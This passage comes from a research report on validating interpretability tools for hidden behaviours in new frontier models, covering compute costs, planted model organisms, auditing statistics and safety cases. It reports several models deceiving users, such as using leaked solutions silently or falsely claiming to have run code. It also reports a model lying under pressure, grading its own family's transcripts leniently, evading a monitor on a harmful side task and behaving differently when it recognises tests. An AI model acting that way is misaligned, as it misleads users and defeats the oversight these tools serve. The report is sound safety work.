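where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between base models. Suppose that researchers make 100 variants of each of four base models and that ρ is 0.5. The 400 variants are then worth 400/50.5, or about 8 independent cases. With 1,000 variants of each, the answer is still about 8. The real value of ρ for interpretability tools is unknown, and measuring it would itself require more base models.

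Variants of the same base model do help with questions about what differs between them. Researchers could use existing variants to train a selector that accounts for the type of behaviour or the training method, as long as they apply it only to that base model. This would be useful to a developer that fine-tunes one model for many customers, but it would not help them choose a tool for the next base model.

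### Testing a selector on a new family

A proper test of a selector would leave out a whole model family. Leaving out one model at a time would be too easy, because other models from the same family would remain in the selector's training data. To test on Qwen, for example, the researchers would remove every Qwen model, including fine-tuned variants. They would also have to remove models from other families that were trained on Qwen's outputs, because distillation can carry habits and style from one family to another.

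They would then use only the remaining families to make every choice, including which tools to consider, which features to measure and how to set each tool's threshold. They would use the selector to choose a tool for each Qwen case and record whether the tool succeeded. They would repeat this for each family and average the results, giving each family equal weight so that one with 700 variants doesn't outweigh one with 50.

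The researchers should mainly compare the selector with the tool that was best on average in the training families. Comparing it with the tool that turns out to be best on Qwen would be unfair, since nobody could have known in advance which tool that would be. They should also test a selector that knows only each model's family. This selector has no useful information about a left-out family, so if it still beats the tool that was best on average, data from that family have probably leaked into training.

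If a selector beat the fixed tool on four of the five families, that would be weak evidence that it was better. A selector with a 50% chance of winning on each family would win on at least four with a probability of 19%, and on all five with a probability of about 3% (1 in 32).

### What still helps on a frontier model

Even a selector that passed this test might fail on a new frontier model. The test measures how well the selector handles a family that resembles the others, but a frontier model may be larger than any model in the training data, use a different architecture such as a looped transformer, and have abilities that no earlier model had. Such a model doesn't come from what COSEAL's definition calls the distribution D, for which the developers optimised the selector.

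The usual kind of selector is particularly bad at predicting cases outside its training data. Cenikj, Petelin and Kostovska all used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of training cases and predicts the average result of that group. If the largest model in the training data has 72 billion parameters, the forest makes the same prediction for that model and for any larger one that is otherwise identical. A straight-line formula would make a different prediction for the larger model, but there would be no data at that size to test whether it was better.

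With a small portfolio of tools, the developer doesn't have to predict which single tool will work. The developer can build one as Feurer and colleagues did, by starting with the best tool and repeatedly adding whichever tool covers the most remaining failures. In the invented example above, tool B would be worth adding because it succeeds on 15 cases where A fails. A tool C that succeeded on 50 cases, all of which A also handled, would add nothing, even though it is better than B on average. Choosing the portfolio still relies on results from older models, but its success doesn't depend on the same tool remaining the best.

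Portfolios work especially well for logic puzzles because anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, so one success among several solvers is enough. But an auditor whose tools disagree may not know which one is right. If three tools each falsely flag 5% of honest answers, and their errors are independent, about 14% of honest answers will get at least one flag. A portfolio is therefore most useful when the auditor can check a lead in some other way. For example, if an activation oracle suggests that a model is hostile to AI regulation, the auditor can ask the model to write about regulation in many settings.

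Trial runs are also still useful because they test tools on the new model instead of relying on results from older ones. The developer could plant a few simple behaviours in a copy of the model and see which tools find them. The developer would still have to infer how well the tools find natural behaviours from how well they find planted ones, but within the same model.

A selector should also be able to abstain when a new model is too different from those in its training data. Cenikj and colleagues measured how different their problem collections were by pooling two of them, pairing each problem with a similar one, and counting the pairs with one problem from each collection. For six-dimensional problems, the count was mostly below 6% of the maximum. That would have been a good reason not to trust a selector trained on one collection to work on the other. A developer could compare a new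 model's features with those of earlier models in a similar way, and run the whole portfolio if the distance is large.

Such a check can only detect differences that the features measure. Cenikj and colleagues summarise earlier research in which algorithms performed differently on problems with similar features. A frontier model could likewise have the same number of layers as an open model and a similar A_lin, but have learned to hide a behaviour in a way that no feature measures. The selector would then confidently choose a tool when it should have abstained.

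## What does it cost to validate a tool again on a frontier model?

There are too few models to train a reliable selector, so a developer who wants to know how well a tool works on a new model has to test it there. We can estimate the computing costs fairly well. The cost of preparing test cases with known answers is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many the developer needs and how much work each one takes.

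### What a developer can reuse

A developer can reuse prompts, training recipes and descriptions of behaviours from one validation to the next, because they don't depend on the model. Activations have to be collected again for each new model, and every tool trained on them has to be retrained.

| Part of the cost | What the developer can reuse | What the developer must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Prompts and code | Run the prompts through every checkpoint |
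| Building the tool | The training recipe | Train the tool for every base model |
| Planting behaviours | Documents and example chats | Fine-tune every base model |
| Labelling | Labels for what users ask | Label what the new model knows and does |
| Running audits | The investigator and its instructions | Run all the audits for every base model |
| Staff time | Most of the software | Fix errors, choose layers and read the results |

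Validating a tool on a new checkpoint of the same base model takes less work than validating it on a new base model. Since activation oracles can read fine-tuned variants of the model they were trained on, a developer could train an oracle on an early checkpoint and only test it on later ones. The test is still necessary because later training can make a tool less accurate, as happened to the truthfulness probes after Llama's chat training.

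Whether old labels still apply to a new model depends on what they describe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a probe that detects people using a model for cyberattacks. The paper uses one fixed policy and one target model, and whether the probe would transfer to other deployed systems is an open question. A developer could run the same labelled transcripts through a new model and fit a new probe to its activations, although the new model might have answered differently. Labels for lies are harder to reuse, because a statement that was a lie for the old model may be an honest mistake for the new one.

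A language model acting as a judge produced the labels for the cyber probe, which saves human time but limits what a test can show. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pieces of text are real misuse, and the judge recognises all 100 but also wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as misuse. The judge would then label 199 pieces as misuse, including 99 harmless ones. A perfect probe would flag only the 100 real ones, so it would seem to miss almost half of the misuse. People would have to check at least the cases where the probe and the judge disagree.

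Researchers outside the company sometimes save money by using published tools, but these are available for only some models. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It also included transcoders, similar networks that imitate a feed-forward layer, but only for the smallest model. More than a year later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported no known public transcoders for Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B, two popular open models.

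### Computing time

To collect activations, the developer runs text through the model once. This takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight that helps process that token. For a billion tokens and 100 billion active parameters, that is

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 500,000 seconds, or about 139 hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $420.

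Storing the activations could be a bigger problem. If each activation has 10,000 two-byte numbers, a billion tokens take up 20 terabytes per layer, or 2,000 terabytes for 100 layers. Developers can avoid storing all this data by training the tool while the model runs and then discarding the activations.

The tools need very different amounts of training text. A probe might need 20,000 labelled texts of 1,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* were trained on about 65 million tokens. SAEs need far more. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model were trained on 4 billion tokens if they had about 16,000 features, and on 16 billion if they had about a million.

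The SAEs themselves also take computing time. With P active parameters in the model, N tokens, d numbers per activation, m features per SAE and L layers with an SAE, the total is roughly

2PN + 12dmNL

The first term is the compute for running the model, which produces activations for all the layers at once. The second is the compute for training the SAEs, which takes six operations per token for each of an SAE's 2dm weights.

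Real training takes longer than such formulas predict. Training an oracle took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the similar H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. At about six operations per parameter per token, which covers both collecting the activations and training the oracle, the estimates are about 2 and 19 hours, so both runs took nearly five times as long as estimated. For this reason, the table also shows each estimate multiplied by five. The table assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and 100 layers, and the same GPU speed and price as before.

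| Tool | Tokens | GPU-hours by the formula | GPU-hours × 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 20 million | 3 | 14 | $40 |
| Activation oracle | 65 million | 27 | 135 | $400 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, one layer | 4 billion | 560 | 2,800 | $8,400 |
| The same for all layers | 4 billion | 1,090 | 5,400 | $16,000 |
| SAE with a million features, one layer | 16 billion | 3,600 | 17,800 | $53,000 |
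| The same for all layers | 16 billion | 136,000 | 678,000 | $2 million |

For small SAEs, most of the compute goes to running the model, so covering all 100 layers takes only twice as much as covering one. For large SAEs, most of it goes to training the SAEs, and covering all the layers takes 38 times as much. The token counts come from a much smaller model, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would need more tokens. New methods could also reduce the number needed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained its own kind of SAE on 50 million tokens, after measuring general statistics of the activations on 500 million.

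Retraining an oracle takes so little compute that a developer could do it for every checkpoint. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes separate oracles trained on a base model and on fine-tuned variants of it, with a typical run taking about 18 hours on one older A100 GPU. The paper studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a developer still needs to test each retrained oracle, even if the training recipe hasn't changed.

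Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the more complex tool that Vitenko moved between Qwen models, probably cost much more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic builds an NLA from two copies of the target model, training one to describe activations and the other to rebuild them from the descriptions. The two train together by reinforcement learning, so the first has to write a new description for every training example. There seems to be no public figure for what this costs on a frontier model.

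### Planting behaviours and running the audits

A developer can reuse much of the training data for planted behaviours. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents per behaviour about a fictitious model called PRISM-4, then told each organism in its instructions that it was PRISM-4. The same documents could therefore plant the behaviour in any model given the same instructions.

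The training against confession is harder to reuse. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated system search for prompts that made their organisms confess, had another model rewrite the confessions as harmless answers, and trained the organisms on those answers. A different base model may confess in response to different prompts, so the search has to start again.

The fine-tuning itself is cheap because it trains only a small set of added weights. If each document has 500 tokens, planting one behaviour in the model from the table would take about 30 GPU-hours, including the factor of five. A set of AuditBench's size needs up to 84 training runs, 28 to plant the behaviours and 56 to train the models not to confess to them. If every run took 30 GPU-hours, the total would be about 2,500 GPU-hours, or $7,500.

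The audits can cost much more. Testing 56 organisms with 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs of each combination, takes 11,648 audits. The investigator writes about 25,000 tokens in each audit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $40 per million output tokens, so the writing costs $1 per audit. But the investigator also rereads the conversation at every turn. If it takes 30 turns and rereads 30,000 tokens each time, it processes 900,000 input tokens, which adds $7.20 per audit at the full input price. All the audits together would then cost about $95,000.

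A cheaper investigator reduces this cost a lot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists prices of $10 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million input tokens cached from an earlier turn. If nearly all the input is cached, an audit costs about $0.43 and the grid about $5,000. A developer validating a single tool also needs only two configurations instead of 13, the investigator with the tool and without it. Running both takes 1,792 audits, which would cost between $800 and $15,000.

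Anthropic already runs automated audits on a similar scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 investigations per model. Two investigator models each explored about 2,100 scenarios. These audits measure how the model behaves, but they don't test a tool against known answers.

Making the tools usable is a larger burden. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their white-box tools too long and noisy for an agent. Their SAE and oracle tools needed several stages of filtering, which they developed on 12 of the 56 organisms using quick tests of whether the output was informative. A developer might have to adjust these filters for a new model, and would then need other organisms for the final test, because a tool may do unusually well on the cases used to improve it. The SAE's success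 with the organism hostile to AI regulation may be an example, since that organism was one of the 12.

### How many known cases are enough

Suppose that a tool misses a share q of hidden behaviours. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it finds n in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A developer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below q needs enough successes in a row to make this chance 5% or less.

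| Miss rate to rule out | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If a tool found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, the developer could conclude only that the tool's miss rate is probably below about 19%. To get that bound down to 5%, the tool would have to find 59 behaviours without a miss. Even a tool that misses only 2% of behaviours has a 30% chance of doing that. The developer can decide in advance to allow one miss, but would then need to test 93 behaviours, or 124 to allow two.

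Repeating an audit doesn't provide new independent cases. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 896 times, with 64 runs for each of 14 behaviours. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between behaviours, these 896 runs are equivalent to about 28 independent cases, according to the formula for grouped data from the previous section. The developer would learn more from a few runs on each of 59 behaviours than from many runs on each of 14.

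At 30 GPU-hours per run and two runs per organism, training 59 organisms would cost about $11,000, so computing time would not prevent this. It would be harder to think of 59 realistic behaviours that differ enough to count as separate cases, and to check that each organism has its behaviour. The 95% confidence also applies only to behaviours like those on the developer's list. It may not extend to behaviours that a model picked up during ordinary training, which *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests could be much harder to find.

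False alarms are easier to measure for a probe, because harmless answers are plentiful. If none of 299 independent harmless answers triggers an alarm, the developer can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. In AuditBench's auditing games, the investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so the success rate doesn't measure how often a tool leads to false accusations. To measure that, the developer would also have to audit models with no planted behavior.

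Developers can also confirm some misbehaviour that nobody planted, which could reduce the number of organisms they need. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the files, for example in an earlier version of the program. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Its actions during the task can show whether it opened the file with the solution, so a developer could check whether a white-box tool detects the copying. At that rate, about 85 tasks would produce 59 cases. However, this is a minor kind of dishonesty, and all the cases are alike.

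Anthropic also runs MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, and the version in the Mythos 5.1 card has 904 prompts. Each answer that contradicts a stated belief is a possible test case for a lie detector, and the labels fit the new model because the test records that model's own beliefs. These lies are fairly easy to detect, because Mythos 5.1 often wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false and then made it anyway. A tool that reads activations would therefore have to do better than a monitor that reads the reasoning.

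### Time before release

Anthropic released four new models or upgrades in ten weeks: Fable and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and Fable and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A month-long validation would often still be running when the next model came out.

A developer can finish most of the computing quickly by using more GPUs. Even the $2 million set of SAEs would take only 28 days on 1,000 GPUs, and the audits can run in parallel. Debugging is harder to speed up. *Gemma Scope* offers several possible explanations for why its transcoders compared less well with SAEs than earlier work had suggested: transcoders might be less suited to larger or more modern models, the training details might have helped SAEs more, or there might have been an error in the new code or the earlier researchers' code. Anyone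 who rebuilds a tool and gets a disappointing result has to sort through the same kinds of explanation before the release date.

A developer can gain time by starting validation on an early checkpoint. Anthropic normally evaluates the final version of a model, but all the activations in its white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot. The developer still has to check that the tool transfers from the snapshot to the released model, which is a smaller claim than transfer between different models. It could run the same labelled examples through both versions and compare the error rates.

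Outside evaluators have less time and access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had 10 business days of API access to Opus 5.5 for its capability tests. METR (2026) dates its observations of an early Mythos 5.2 snapshot to 23 September, 47 days before the release. An API normally provides answers but no activations, so METR couldn't use it to repeat a white-box validation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of the August risk report, relied on that report alone.

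### What developers report

Anthropic has published the most detail about white-box tools on its own frontier models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that the company trained an SAE on a late snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The SAE covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic then used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered most for the model's actions. So it rebuilt the tool for the new model, but saved money by covering a single layer. It also monitored the model's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning.

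The company has also repeated some tests with known answers on a frontier model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On all three models, they tested how well the descriptions captured information such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative as NLA training went on. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt. They also showed that agents with an NLA did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

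These tests show that the descriptions contain real information and can help an investigator. They don't measure the share of hidden motives an NLA would miss in Opus 4.6, because nobody has a list of that model's hidden motives.

By the summer, Anthropic's published conclusions about alignment drew on such tools. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew they were wrong. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and used an NLA to look for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

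In one example, Mythos 5.1 told a user that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The NLA's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". This was correct, but anyone who had read the transcript and knew that the model had no tools could have guessed it. The section on the NLA gives no error rate and no results on planted behaviours in Mythos 5.1, so it shows how the tool was used but does not validate it again.

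Without error rates, comparisons between models are uncertain. Anthropic uses a white-box pipeline to measure how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of audit transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 may really be more aware of tests, or the pipeline may detect this awareness more reliably in that model. If the true share was 45% for both Mythos models, and the pipeline caught 78% of these cases in Mythos 5.1 and 96% in Mythos 5.2, it would report 35% and 43% with no false alarms. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need transcripts from each model where it already knows whether the model treated the situation as a test and acted differently because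 of it.

Google uses probes in the Gemini systems it offers to the public. The acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) give some idea of the staff this takes. They list 15 people who worked on adding the probes to production, and others who helped with datasets, software and a version of Gemini that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Such a version is useful for collecting examples of misuse, and each new model needs its own. The acknowledgements don't show how long anyone spent, and much of the effort probably went into software that Google can reuse.

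Even a small team can cost more than the computing. Assuming each person costs the company $10,000 a week, five people working for four weeks would cost $200,000, more than any item in these estimates except the largest set of SAEs. OpenAI has said less about such tools for GPT-6 Astra, but it states in the system card that it is investigating activation monitoring.

### A staged procedure

Since most of the cost is in the later steps, a developer can save money by dropping weak tools early. The developer can start on an early snapshot with the cheapest version of each tool. If there are labels, the developer would refit a probe on the new model's activations. Without labels, the developer can carry the old probe over with a map, which may need only a few prompts of the right kind. The developer would also train an oracle, and perhaps an SAE for one layer, for a total of about $9,000 at the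 prices above.

The next step is to run quick checks that need no planted behaviours. The probe should beat a random direction and a classifier that reads only the text. The oracle should name a secret word, and the tools should detect leaked answers and prompted lies. These checks can reveal a wrong layer or a bug within hours. A tool that still fails them after someone has looked for errors isn't worth testing further.

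The tools that pass can then be tested on a few planted behaviours. Planting five behaviours in two ways each takes 20 training runs and costs about $1,800. Auditing each of the ten resulting model organisms 16 times with a tool and 16 times without it takes 320 audits. Five behaviours are enough to reject a bad tool, since one that misses half of all behaviours has only a 3% chance of finding all five. But a tool that finds all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45%, so the test can't certify a good one.

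The full suite, with 59 or more distinct behaviours, makes sense only if a decision depends on the tool's miss rate. A tool that just suggests leads doesn't need it, because people can check each lead in other ways and a miss leaves them no worse off than before. But the miss rate matters when a developer treats the absence of findings as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. If Anthropic would not make that claim without the white-box results, it needs to know how often the tools behind those results miss something.

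After that, each new checkpoint needs only the quick checks and a comparison with the last one, unless the results have changed. A new base model requires the full procedure again.

### Work for automated researchers

AI agents already do much of this work. They write the training documents, search for prompts that make an organism confess, investigate the models and judge the guesses. Human teams can play an auditing game on a given organism only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones can repeat the game as often as the developer likes, which makes a grid of 11,648 audits possible.

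Agents could also reduce the time people spend rebuilding tools. METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, partly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error and finding the best layer for a probe are similar tasks, since a program can measure the result. A judgment about whether 59 planted behaviours resemble those a frontier model might develop is much harder to check, so agents are likely to save less work there.

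A developer also has to decide whether to let the new model help validate a tool that will be used on it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when it was told that Claude had written them. In another test, Anthropic instructed the model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded 16–17% of the time even when the monitor could read its reasoning. Because the model was following instructions, this test doesn't show that it would choose to do so on its own. But a model with a hidden aim could use the same ability to weaken a tool meant to detect it, so it is safer to give the validation work to an older model and have people check a sample.

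## What does this mean for safety cases?

Even after thorough testing, a developer has to decide how much weight to give its tools' results on the new model. It can set out that decision in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

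*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system the case covers and how people will use it. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough. The evidence is what the developer has measured or observed, and the arguments are the reasons why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. People writing a safety case usually start with one main claim and break it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly.

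Here is a short invented case for a model called M.

- Scope: the company's own programmers will use M for six months.
- Objective: the chance that M has a hidden tendency to deceive its users must be below 2%.
- Main claim: M is acceptably safe for this use.
- Supporting claim: M very probably has no hidden tendency to deceive.
- Evidence 1: tool T found no deceptive behaviour in M.
- Evidence 2: on model A, tool T found 27 of 30 deceptive behaviours that researchers had planted.

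A real case would also cover other dangers, but even this small one has a gap. The first piece of evidence is about M and the second is about A. Together they support the claim only if T is about as reliable on M as it was on A. The case depends on this transfer claim without stating it, and neither piece of evidence supports it.

If the author adds the transfer claim as a separate line, readers can look for reasons to reject it, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater can undermine the conclusion even when all the evidence is correct. T may have found 27 of 30 behaviours in A and nothing in M, and the conclusion may still not follow.

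| Defeater | Why the result on model A may not apply | What the author could show |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | The layer that T reads may do a different job in M, or run several times per token | T's assumptions hold in M, and T passes quick checks there |
| Different training | A habit from ordinary training may leave weaker traces than a planted one | T finds behaviours planted in M by several methods |
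| Untested task | The 30 test behaviours may not include the kind of deception M has | The test behaviours cover the kinds that matter for this use |
| Missing baseline | Ordinary questioning might have found the same 27 behaviours | T finds behaviours that questioning misses |

The developer can check for the first defeater before running any test, because it knows how it built M. Outside readers of the case may not know this; the public learned from press reports that GPT-6 Astra used looped layers. Different training is harder to rule out, even for the developer, because how easily a tool finds a habit can depend heavily on how the model learned it. Nobody can fully rule out the third defeater, because that would require a list of every kind of deception M could have learned.

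### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a clean result in numbers. Let p be the probability that the problem exists before the test, q the share of such problems that the tool misses, and f the share of problem-free models on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the problem exists is

P(problem | clean) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − f))

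Suppose p is 10% and there are no false alarms. If the tool misses 10% of problems, the result is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If it misses half, the result is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The invented case would meet its 2% objective with the first miss rate but not the second, although the evidence about M is the same.

The author doesn't know which miss rate applies to M. One way to include this uncertainty is to let t be the probability that the tool transfers, and to assume that it finds nothing at all if it doesn't. The tool's overall miss rate is then

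q = t · q_A + (1 − t)

where q_A is its miss rate on model A. The table shows the probability that M has the problem after a clean result, starting again from 10%.

| Probability that the tool transfers | Tool misses 10% on model A | Tool misses 1% on model A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Making the tool ten times better on model A lowers the remaining risk tenfold if the tool is certain to transfer, but only from 3.9% to 3.3% if the chance of transfer is 70%. More work on model A would do little for this case. To meet the 2% objective with the first tool, the author has to be at least 91% sure that it transfers. Little in the research on base models, training methods and architectures would justify that much confidence about a new frontier model.

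Assuming that a tool fails completely if it doesn't transfer well is pessimistic, since it may still find some problems. But the table also assumes that the tool is equally likely to transfer whether or not M has the problem, which makes the estimates too optimistic. A model that has learned to deceive may also have learned to leave few traces, and the tool would then be least likely to work on the models where it matters. So t should be the chance that the tool works on M if M is deceptive.

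The miss rate measured on model A is uncertain too. The tool found 27 of 30 behaviours, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 24%. That rate would leave a risk of 2.6% even if the tool transferred perfectly.

The starting figure of 10% is a guess, and readers may disagree about it. It helps to write the calculation in terms of odds. With no false alarms,

odds after the test = odds before the test × q

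If a tool that misses 10% of problems finds nothing, the odds that the model has a problem fall by a factor of ten, whatever the reader believed beforehand. A reader who started at a 10% probability ends at 1.1%, and one who started at 50% ends at 9.1%. The author can therefore report q, with the evidence for it on this model, and readers can apply it to their own starting estimates. They can't do this if the author reports only that the tool found nothing.

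### Why several clean results don't multiply

Someone writing a safety case might hope to make up for one doubtful tool by using several. If three tools each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, the three together will miss only 0.1%. If the risk of a problem was 10% before testing, three clean results would then lower it to about 0.01%.

Researchers can check whether the three tools miss the same organisms. But even if the tools' misses are independent on the organisms, they may not be on a real problem, because all three miss rates depend on the assumption that the real problem resembles the planted ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the real problem is of a different kind that none of the tools can detect.

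| Clean results | Risk if the misses are independent | Risk with a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Two tools | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Three tools | 0.01% | 2.2% |

Adding more tools would not bring the last figure below 2.2%. The only way to lower that limit is to reduce the 20%, for example by testing on organisms made in a different way.

Tools seem to share blind spots. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, integrated training made habits harder to find with both activation oracles and the logit lens, and nearly all the tools on AuditBench lost their advantage on the same group of organisms.

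A missing baseline leads to a similar mistake. Suppose ordinary questioning finds 24 of the 30 behaviours in model A, and questioning with tool T finds the same 24 plus three more. If both results transfer to M, a clean result from questioning alone lowers the risk from 10% to 2.2%, and adding T lowers it to 1.1%. An author who treats the two results as independent tests, with miss rates of 20% and 10%, will multiply the miss rates and put the risk at 0.2%, which counts the 24 behaviours twice. To avoid this error, the author needs to know how many behaviours T finds that questioning misses.

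### Nanda's argument about high reliability

Many researchers have hoped that interpretability could support a much stronger claim than the one in the invented case. A deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but it seems much harder for it to fake its internal processing. If so, interpretability would be the best, or even the only, way to be sure that a very capable model is not deceptive.

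Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who used to hold this view, argued against it in 2025. He thinks people who make the argument see the flaws of behavioural tests clearly but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Current tools represent activations with some error and miss things. Researchers have no ground truth about what happens inside a model, so they can't easily measure how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside the tidy structures that researchers like to study.

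Nanda's most important point for safety cases is that it is very hard to show that something is absent from a model. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception can test it, but if they find none, they can't tell whether it is absent or their search missed it. Nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand, whether 90% or 99.99%, before finding nothing was meaningful evidence of absence. Nanda is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

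He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and he doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are better. He suggests 99.9% as a rough threshold for high reliability. He recommends using interpretability as one layer among several. A tool that misses many things still helps if it misses different things from the other layers, but three tools tested on the same organisms may miss much the same things.

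A target like 99.9% would be out of reach today. To lower the probability of a problem from 10% to 0.1%, a tool would have to miss less than 1% of problems on the new model. Showing this would take more than 300 different test behaviours with no misses, many times more than any auditing benchmark has.

One reply is that most safety cases need less than this. If the author of the invented case could show that T finds at least half of hidden problems in M, a clean result would nearly halve the risk, which may be useful alongside other evidence. Nanda would probably agree, since he supports using imperfect tools. He also says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and AI systems now do a growing share of research. Faster research could produce much better tools, but an author would still need to show that they work on the model being assessed.

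Barez and colleagues take a similar position in their survey. They treat interpretability as one method among many, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks.

### Four ways to write the case

The most direct way to address the transfer claim is to test the tool again on the new model. This replaces an assumption with a measurement, and it catches differences nobody thought to look for. Khan and colleagues had no reason to expect their way of choosing SAE features to work backwards on Qwen until they tried it. The main objection, apart from cost and time, is that a smaller transfer claim remains. The developer can measure how well the tool finds behaviours planted in M, but must still assume that the result carries over to the unplanted behaviours the safety case is about.

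Alternatively, the author can argue that the new model is similar enough to an old one and state the limits of the argument. Anthropic has done this for a whole risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic argued the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope.

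The best argument for this approach is that developers release models every few weeks, and many differ little from the one before. Stating the limits of the old evidence also lets everyone know in advance when it will no longer apply. The main objection is that researchers don't yet know which similarities matter. ViT-Base and CLIP share an architecture, but different attribution methods worked best on each. The risk that a tool will fail also accumulates across releases. If a tool has a 95% chance of continuing to work at each new release, and the developer never retests it, the chance that it still works after ten releases is about 60%.

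A more cautious author can use the tool only to find problems, not to rule them out, and omit clean results from the safety case. The author then doesn't need to know the tool's miss rate, because people can check each possible problem it flags in other ways, and a miss leaves the case no weaker than it would be without the tool.

The objection is partly that giving clean results no weight discards evidence. If an alarm from T would be evidence of a problem, then the absence of an alarm must be at least slight evidence against one. That evidence may be very weak, since a clean result from a tool that finds only 1% of problems lowers a 10% risk to 9.9%. People may also fail to follow the rule in practice. Managers who know that the interpretability team found nothing will probably feel reassured, even if the safety case leaves that result out. And if the developer uses the tool's alarms to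 retrain the model until the alarms stop, the retraining may have removed the problem or only the traces that the tool detects.

Finally, a safety case can rest on other evidence, such as tests showing that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe undetected. Such a case doesn't depend on knowing what the model is trying to do, so a hidden motive that every tool misses would not undermine it. But this evidence goes out of date as models improve, and a model may hide some of its abilities during tests. Behavioural evidence also has a transfer problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

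For a new base model, it is safest to start by using the tool only to find problems. After testing the tool on that model, the developer can give some weight to clean results, based on a cautious estimate of how often the tool misses problems. The argument that the tool will still work because the models are similar is much easier to defend for a later checkpoint of the same base model, since the developer can compare the tool's results on the same examples across both checkpoints.

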